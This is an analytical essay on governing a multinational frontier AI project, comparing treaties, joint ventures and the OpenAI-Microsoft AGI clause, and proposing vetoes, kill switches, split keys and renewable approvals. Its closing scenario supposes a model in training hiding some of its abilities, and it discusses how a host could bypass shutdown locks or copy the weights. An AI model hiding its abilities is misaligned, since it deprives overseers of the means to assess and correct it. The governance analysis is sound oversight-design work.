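Negotiators choose notice periods to suit the problem a treaty addresses. Helfer reports Koremenos's finding that notice tends to be longer where members are tempted to cheat. Members of those treaties may leave more or less often than others for reasons unrelated to the notice period, so simply comparing exit rates can't show how much the longer notice helps.

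A treaty can also bind a state after it has left. *Balancing International Commitments and Democratic Accountability* (Huikuri and Shim, 2025) examines why investment treaties differ in how long a state stays bound after deciding to withdraw. Some have a clause that protects existing investors for ten to twenty years after the treaty ends. The founders of an AI project could use a similar clause to keep a former member bound by secrecy rules, as Urenco's treaty does. They would still need a way to punish a former member that broke those rules.

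### Why companies buy out their partners

Joint ventures end much more often than international organisations lose members. In a 1988 study of about 150 joint ventures in the United States, the management scholar Bruce Kogut found that nearly half had ended within the period he covered.

In *Joint Ventures and the Option to Expand and Acquire* (1991), Kogut followed 92 manufacturing ventures and separated those the partners closed from those that were bought, usually by one of the partners. Ventures were more likely to be bought when their market grew faster than expected, but no more likely to be closed when it slumped unexpectedly. Kogut concluded that companies often use a joint venture as an option, paying for part of a business now so that they can buy the rest if it does well.

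Suppose companies A and B each pay half the cost of a factory that costs 100 to build. If the market grows, the factory will be worth 160 under joint ownership, or 200 if A owns all of it and can combine it with its other plants. If the market disappoints, it will be worth 40. The two outcomes are equally likely, so without a buyout the partners would only break even on average. But they can agree that A may buy B's half for 90.

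| | A's gain or loss | B's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|
| The market grows and A buys B's half | +60 | +40 |
| The market disappoints and they keep it | −30 | −30 |
| Average | +15 | +5 |

Both companies do better than break even because they expect the partnership to end if the business succeeds. A study that treated every buyout as a failure would therefore misclassify these successes. Kogut's data are limited to American manufacturing in the 1970s and 1980s and come partly from a questionnaire, which companies with an embarrassing failure may have been less willing to answer.

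Researchers disagree about whether equal ownership helps. In 1991 Joel Bleeke and David Ernst of McKinsey studied 49 alliances between large companies and judged 60% of the equally owned ones successful, compared with 31% of the others. But in the early 1980s Peter Killing had studied 37 ventures and found that those run mainly by one parent did better than those managed by both. In 2004 Charles Dhanaraj and Paul Beamish examined nearly 13,000 foreign subsidiaries of Japanese companies and found that the Japanese owner was much more likely to lose or give up a stake of less than 20% than a large one.

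Killing measured who managed the business, while Bleeke and Ernst measured who owned it. Two companies can each own half and still let one of them, or an independent manager, make the daily decisions. That would avoid many of the delays of joint management without letting either owner ignore the other. The Japanese results are harder to apply to a project with equal partners, since a company may drop a small stake simply because it never cared much about it.

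### Naming a price to end a deadlock

When a joint venture has two equal owners, either can block a decision, so their contract usually includes a deadlock clause. The clause may first send the dispute to the two chief executives, then to a mediator or, for a technical question, an expert. Some contracts give the chair a casting vote. If none of this works, the owners may have to sell the business, close it or let one buy out the other.

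Under a "shotgun" clause, one owner names a price for a half share, and the other must either buy or sell at that price. Suppose the whole business is worth 100 to either owner, so each half is worth 50. If the first owner names 40, the second can buy the first's half and gain 10. If the first names 60, the second can sell and gain 10. The first owner therefore does best to name 50.

That reasoning assumes both owners can pay. If the second owner can raise only 30, the first can name a price of 31, and the second has to sell a share worth 50 for 31. Going first wouldn't help the second owner. If it named 50, the first could choose to sell, and the second would owe money it didn't have. The second can safely name no more than 30, and the first would gladly buy at that price.

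Lawyers can soften this with a minimum price, an independent valuation or several months to find a lender. In an AI project, a poorer state might struggle to borrow against a system whose abilities were secret, and its parliament might need longer than the contract allowed. The partner that ran the system would also know much better what it was worth. If the other partner named a price, the operator could buy when it was too low and sell when it was too high.

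A fair price might not solve the problem either. A company that sells its half of a factory at a fair price has usually got what it wanted from the investment, but a government that sold its share of a frontier AI system would leave its former partner in sole control of the system.

### What the counts miss when power is at stake

These studies are most useful for estimating how often a project might lose a member for ordinary reasons, such as a budget cut or a change of policy. They are much less useful for estimating the chance of a takeover. The studies of international organisations count formal departures and closures, so a state that took over a joint data centre but kept attending meetings would still be counted as a member. The studies of companies do record changes of control, but these are mostly sales between firms that could go to court if the buyer didn't pay.

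The average also gives every exit equal weight, although one can matter more than hundreds of others. About 190 states have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which is meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and only North Korea has announced its withdrawal. It gave the required three months' notice in March 1993, then suspended the withdrawal one day before it took effect. In January 2003 it declared that it had to wait only the one remaining day. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006.

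## What the cases have in common and what changes with AI

Counts of exits and closures don't measure whether partners keep their powers, so evidence on that has to come from the detailed cases. Three of the nine arrangements examined in detail still operate.

| Case | Who could act alone | Who held the asset | Voting rule | Cost of leaving | How long joint control lasted | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
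| Quebec Agreement's consent clause | The United States | The United States | Each needed the other's consent | Low for the United States, apart from uranium | 1943 to 1948 | Britain traded away its veto |
| Thor missiles | The United States, with other weapons | Britain had the missiles, the United States the warheads | Two keys | The United States would lose launch sites, Britain the missiles | 1959 to 1963 | Britain retired them as American support ran out |
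| Intelsat | The United States, later Europe too | All members, though an American company ran the satellites until 1979 | Weighted votes | Low | 1964 to 2001 | The members privatised it |
| Urenco | Each partner, in time | Each partner has a plant | Unanimity | A year's notice and lasting secrecy duties | Since 1970 | It continues |
| Iran's stake in Eurodif | France | France | French majority | Iran lost its right to uranium | 1975 to 1979 | Iran repudiated the deal, and France later refused deliveries |
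| CERN | Hardly anyone, at the same scale | CERN, on French and Swiss land | One state, one vote | Loss of access and past contributions | Since the 1950s | It continues |
| International Space Station | Nobody, at short notice | Each partner owns its parts | Consensus, with NASA settling many disputes | High until a replacement is ready | Since 1998 | It continues |
| Franco-German fighter | France | Nobody had built one, but the companies had the know-how | Three governments had to agree, and companies could refuse to bid | Low | 2017 to 2026 | Break-up |
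| OpenAI and Microsoft's AGI clause | Both, increasingly | OpenAI had the models, Microsoft the computers and a licence | OpenAI declared AGI, from 2025 with an expert panel | High at first, lower once each had other partners | 2019 to 2026 | The companies renegotiated it |

Some of these partnerships lasted longer than the powers their members had agreed on. Britain and the United States kept exchanging nuclear information after Britain gave up its veto, and OpenAI still works with Microsoft without the AGI clause. Both partnerships kept the same number of members, so counting members would not have revealed either change.

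### Four explanations

Equal partners have less reason to fear one another, and Urenco has lasted 56 years with three equal shares. But equality isn't necessary, since Intelsat lasted 37 years even though the United States began with seven times as many votes as Britain, the next largest member. The fighter project fits the equality explanation worst. Its three governments wanted equal shares of the work, and their companies fought over the equal split, among other things.

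Mutual dependence explains the space station and the Thor missiles better. It fits the Quebec Agreement worst. In 1947 the United States badly needed uranium that Britain controlled, and Britain wanted American information, yet Britain lost its veto within months. Britain could hand over the uranium in a single deal, and the Americans then needed Britain less. On the station, Russian thrusters and American solar panels have to keep working, so neither side can stockpile what it gets from the other.

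A partner with part of the machinery on its territory can stop work there without winning a vote. Britain could do this with Thor, and each Urenco partner can do it now, but Iran never could at Eurodif. Physical custody explains CERN least well. Of its 25 members, 23 have none of its accelerators on their territory, yet the one-state, one-vote rule has held for about seventy years.

Perhaps partners behave well when they have little to gain by taking the shared asset from the others. This explains the cases better than the idea that partners behave well only when the product has little strategic value, which would cover CERN, Intelsat and the station, but not Urenco, whose technology can make material for bombs. Britain already had the bomb and the other two Urenco partners relied on allies for protection, so arguably none of them had much to gain by seizing the company. The gain from seizure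 might be very small for enrichment plants but very large for a frontier AI system.

These nine cases don't support a firm causal claim. Four yes-or-no explanations can combine in sixteen ways, and nine cases can cover at most nine. The cases also differ in decade, number of partners and whether those partners were allies. Some also influenced one another. For example, Iran built centrifuges derived from Urenco's designs after its investment in Eurodif had brought it no uranium.

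Serious tests of a veto are even rarer. The Dutch refused to let West Germany sell centrifuge designs to Brazil, and West Germany complied, but it lost only part of one sale by doing so. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive but took him back within days because the staff and Microsoft could carry on without the board.

### What a copy is worth

A departing partner can take a copy of the model weights with it, which it could not do with an enrichment plant or a space station. The copy's value depends partly on what Winter-Levy and his co-authors call the "frontier premium", the lead that the best systems have over free or inexpensive ones. If the lead is small, a member loses little by leaving without a copy. A large lead makes the copy worth stealing and the threat of exclusion much more powerful.

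A copy also goes out of date unless its owner can train a successor. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that a large AI data centre typically costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for the computing hardware. American companies already own such sites, while New Zealand would have to start from nothing. Copying therefore does most to improve the strongest partners' alternatives to shared control.

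### Notice periods and building times

Notice periods of three months to a year were short compared with the time it took to build a rival satellite system or enrichment plant. In AI, notice periods and building times are much closer. In this table, the fastest building times and the American lead come from Finke, and the range for the gigawatt-scale sites that Epoch AI tracks comes from GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026).

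| Period | Length |
|---|---|
| Notice to leave Intelsat | 3 months |
| Notice in Finke's proposed AI agreement | 4 months |
| Fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far | About 4 months |
| Lead of American AI models over Chinese ones | About 7 months |
| Notice to leave Urenco or the space station | 12 months |
| Fastest planned construction of a gigawatt-scale data centre | 12 months |
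| Usual range for gigawatt-scale data centres | Just over 1 year to about 3.6 years |

A partner that gave twelve months' notice and broke ground the same day could at best have a gigawatt-scale site when the notice ran out. Most would take longer and would be without a large site for a while after leaving. But a partner that already hosts half of the project's machines would not need to build one. A long notice period therefore mainly restrains the members that could do the least harm by leaving.

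A notice period can also hurt the members that respect it. If the period is twelve months and an outside rival is seven months behind when a member gives notice, the rival will reach the project's current level five months before the period ends.

Governments can act in much less time than any of these periods. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered the company's non-citizen employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that night. The order ended on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). A similar order could shut a joint project's foreign staff out of an American data centre in one evening, whatever notice the treaty required.

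### When punishment comes too late

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* lists three things that would increase a leading AGI project's power relative to the rest of the world: how fast AI improves, how long the rapid improvement lasts, and how little the project relies on others. The essay argues that nobody can yet rule out a very fast, sustained and concentrated leap. A partner that expected such a leap might not fear later punishment, because it could think it would be out of reach by then.

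Governments' beliefs matter here as much as the facts. A state that wrongly expects a decisive advantage may still try to take over, and partners that suspect this have a reason to hold back chips or staff early. The evidence so far is somewhat reassuring, since a seven-month lead is useful but hardly decisive. MacAskill has also become less confident that AI systems doing their own research would produce a sudden leap.

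### Switching off something people rely on

Keeping a Thor missile on the ground added no expense for its owners, but shutting down an AI system stops the income and useful work it provides. Those losses grow as economies come to depend on the system.

Suppose a system adds $100 billion a year to its members' economies, but it has a fault that they think has a 1% chance of causing $2 trillion of damage unless they stop the system for a month to fix it. The expected damage is $20 billion and the stop costs about $8 billion, so they should stop it. If the system later adds $1 trillion a year, the same stop costs about $83 billion, and a government making the same comparison would leave the system running even though the danger is unchanged.

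The members could reduce that disruption by keeping an older, tested model ready to take over. The American order of June 2026 covered only Anthropic's two newest models, so many customers could switch to older ones. Pausing the training of a new model is also less disruptive, because nobody outside the project depends on the model yet.

### What still ties partners together

The allies' leverage over chips depends mainly on ASML, which makes lithography machines in the Netherlands, and TSMC, which runs chip factories in Taiwan. Forethought describes both companies as currently irreplaceable. This leverage covers only new chips, because a chip that has left the factory can run without the manufacturer's permission.

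Energy gives more immediate leverage to a country that supplies it, because cutting the power to a data centre would stop it at once. Quartz (2026) reported that companies expected to open five AI data centres in 2026 with a capacity of a gigawatt or more each, about the output of a large nuclear power plant. But American data centres will mostly run on American electricity, which limits the leverage other countries have over them.

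Large sites are hard to hide. Epoch AI follows construction through satellite images, permits and company disclosures, and its *AI data centers* page links to a November 2026 report on a Huawei site in China. Governments have better tools than a research group. Scher and colleagues propose adding chip sales records, electricity data, whistleblowers and inspections. They would also allow no more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities.

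Finding a building doesn't show what its chips are training, though, so partners would still need inspectors inside. Better algorithms could also let a developer do dangerous work with fewer chips. Scher and colleagues warn that monitoring will get harder the longer governments wait, as chips spread and more suppliers learn to make them.

### A majority holder or none

MacAskill puts political feasibility first among his aims and argues that the United States would not join without a majority. He thinks the allies' threats might not even need to be very credible because under his plan, as he writes in his note for Forethought, "the US still controls the vast majority of what happens". On this view, a US-led project with limited allied checks is the most anyone can realistically get, and it is better than an American project with none. A majority holder can also make decisions quickly.

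A sceptic could use the same fact to argue that the checks would be nominal. The economist Caffarra (2026) makes a similar case in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding* against a looser arrangement, in which Europe would combine its industrial data and skills with American frontier models to try to gain influence. She expects this to make Europe more captive. Iran's shares in Eurodif support her pessimism, but Intelsat supports MacAskill's view, since the United States gave up its majority there within nine years.

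The smaller founders' power depends largely on what they could still do if the United States ignored every vote. With only votes, they could do little except complain or retaliate elsewhere, but if they also had data centres at home and keys that they had to keep renewing, they could stop at least half of the machines. However, MacAskill suspects that the United States would not accept kill switches that other founders could use.

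The alternative is a project without the United States, and so perhaps without a majority holder. Brookings argues that middle powers can keep some technological independence if they act together. If no member held a majority, none could take over by vote, but the Franco-German fighter project failed even without a majority holder. An AI project without the United States would also start well behind the frontier.

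### Narrow and broad vetoes

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026), a study of vetoes in nuclear non-proliferation, research ethics and export controls, recommends attaching a veto to a specific decision. It gives the example of governments that restrict uranium enrichment but not uranium chemistry. The cases in the table tend to support this recommendation. The United States complied with the British veto over sixty missiles but got rid of the British veto over its whole arsenal.

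A veto over one decision doesn't protect members from dangers that arise at other stages. For example, a member that can block only the public release of a model has no say while the developer trains it and uses it internally. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, which was written for a purely American project, suggests four better points for a decision: before the main training begins, after it ends, before staff use the model for their own work, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. A joint project could require members' consent at each point.

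A broad veto would also cover dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the list. But any member could then block any decision to win an unrelated concession, which would discourage the others from investing.

### Who may stop and who must agree to restart

Under the same American plan, even a junior engineer could halt a training run, much as any worker in a Toyota factory can pull a cord to stop the production line. Senior staff would have to approve a pause of more than about an hour. The project's board would need a supermajority to continue past each of the four decision points, and the technical team would first have to present a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that continuing is safe enough.

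Making a project easy to stop and hard to restart makes deadlock safer, because the project stays paused while its members disagree. It also helps saboteurs and members that want to bargain. If six of nine founders must agree to restart, any four can keep the project paused while a rival catches up.

The founders could limit this by using different defaults for training and for services already in use. Training would stay paused until six agreed to resume. A service that hospitals or banks relied on would come back after, say, thirty days unless six voted to keep it off. The second rule is riskier, so the members would need a safe older model to run in the meantime if the fault was serious.

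### Machines, keys and what a leaver keeps

Spreading data centres among members gives each of them a data centre it can switch off. It also creates more places from which someone could steal the model, as Khan stole from Urenco. A training run is harder to spread over long distances because its chips must constantly exchange data. Engineers could in principle split a model so that no country's chips ever held all of it, but this would make the data exchange even more demanding.

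MacAskill mentions a milder variant of the kill switch that the United States might find easier to accept. Each founding country would own a fixed share of the chips and could destroy its own share, but not anyone else's, if it thought others were breaking the agreement. A small founder's threat would be weak, because it would be destroying its own property while the United States kept at least half of the total.

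Distributing keys among countries costs less than distributing data centres, and each country can keep its part at home. Keys are most useful when the machines need regular approval from several governments. The founders would have to balance the risk of seizure against the risk of an accidental shutdown, because a system that stops when approvals fail to arrive will also stop when a cable breaks.

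The founders must also decide what a departing member can take. If it can take a copy of the weights, members have less to fear from expulsion and less reason to seize the model early, but every departure creates a competing project. If it leaves with nothing, the others face less competition, but a weak member can't risk objecting to anything. The agreement between OpenAI and Microsoft is one possible model for a compromise. Microsoft gave up influence over when OpenAI could sell elsewhere, but kept a licence until 2032. A departing state could likewise keep access to existing models for several years, on the remaining members' machines and under the old secrecy rules. It would have little reason to trust that promise, though, if the host had already ignored a vote.

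### Renegotiation and triggers

A date for new talks gives a member that expects to grow stronger a reason to accept poor terms now. Intelsat's renegotiation worked this way, though three years late, because the old terms stayed in force until the members agreed on new ones. Finke points out that when a limit has a fixed expiry date, developers can prepare to race on that day and lobbyists know exactly when to apply pressure. He would let an agreement on AI limits run for five years, with a possible two-year extension, while a new organisation worked out when it would be safe to relax the limits.

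The founders could instead let the terms change by default. If the American share of the votes began at 52% and fell by one point a year, it would be below half after three years unless the members agreed otherwise. The United States would then have to ask for a delay, because stalling would no longer cause one. It might refuse such a clause, or rush its most important decisions through in the first three years.

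Terms can also change automatically when something measurable happens. *Dial E* finds that automatic penalties work better than discretionary ones, though it bases this on a broad reading of three fields rather than a count of cases. Automatic penalties are especially important in a project whose strongest member could otherwise vote against punishing itself.

A good trigger is hard to find. Finke says that conditions that capture the real risk tend to be hard to verify, while simple ones can miss it. Everyone can check a date, and a limit on training compute is fairly easy to check, but as algorithms improve, the same compute produces a more capable model. A trigger based on the number of AI accidents would give someone a reason to cause one. The American nuclear regulator can require reactor designers to expect a large meltdown less than once in 10,000 years, but nobody knows how to calculate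 such a figure for a frontier AI system.

A project could therefore use simple triggers for small, reversible steps and leave larger ones to a vote. Exceeding an agreed compute limit, for example, might automatically pause a training run for two weeks and bring in inspectors. The breach shouldn't automatically transfer ownership or end a member's rights, as OpenAI's declaration of AGI would have done.

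### A host that refuses to stop

Suppose nine founders adopt MacAskill's layout, with half of the chips in the United States, and agree that any six of them can order a shutdown. The chips run only while at least four governments approve, and each approval expires after a week. A test then suggests that a model still in training has hidden some of its abilities. Seven founders vote for a shutdown. The United States refuses because it doubts the test and worries about a Chinese project seven months behind, and one ally supports the refusal.

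| Safeguard | First day | First month | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vote | Puts the United States in breach of the agreement | Gives the others legal grounds to respond | Matters mainly to courts and voters |
| Remote kill switch | The host blocks the signal or guards the switch | No effect | No effect |
| Approvals that must keep arriving | The machines continue on the last approvals | The machines stop within a week, unless the host has bypassed the locks | The host needs other chips |
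| Split key | No effect on weights already in use | Keeps stored models locked | No protection against a copy made in the first week |
| Machines abroad | Half of the computing stops | The host has at most half of the project's chips | The host replaces the rest from its own companies or builds new sites |
| Allied supply cuts | No effect | Little effect | New chips become scarce |
| Monitoring of large sites | Shows that the American site is still drawing power | Shows whether it has stopped | Reveals new sites under construction |

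The American contractor would receive opposite orders from the project and the US government. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI systems in use, explains why the government would probably win. Each company operates its off-switch under domestic law, and an international agreement can only coordinate the rules for using it. Washington could also bar foreign nationals from the site, as it barred them from Anthropic's models in June. The seven would then lose the people best placed to see what was happening inside.

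The first week matters most because the American machines can keep running until the older approvals run out. They will stop then, since only two governments are still approving, but no other safeguard can stop them without American help. Until then, the weights are unencrypted on the chips, so engineers could copy them to machines that American companies own outside the project. Daily approvals would shorten that opportunity to a day. Hardware that erased the weights when someone tampered with it would help more, if the founders could trust its designer.

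If the host fails to copy the weights, it has to go back to an earlier version or start again, with American engineers who remember how they trained the model. If it copies them, it still has fewer chips than before, at least for a while. Suppose the training run had three months left. It would take at least six on half the original chips, and the American lead over the Chinese project could shrink from seven months to four. That is a real loss, and the United States would know about it before it refused.

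Retaliation would come later. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, the United States could block any vote to enforce the agreement, so the seven would need automatic penalties. They might agree in advance that a host in breach would lose its share of the profits and its priority for new chips. The Netherlands could also stop supplying lithography machines. These measures would not affect chips already in American data centres, and the allies would lose sales and perhaps access to American AI.

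The seven might do better to ask for only a one-month pause, with training to resume unless six founders voted to extend it. That would shorten the United States' lead by at most one month and give both sides time to repeat the test and find out whether the model had hidden anything.
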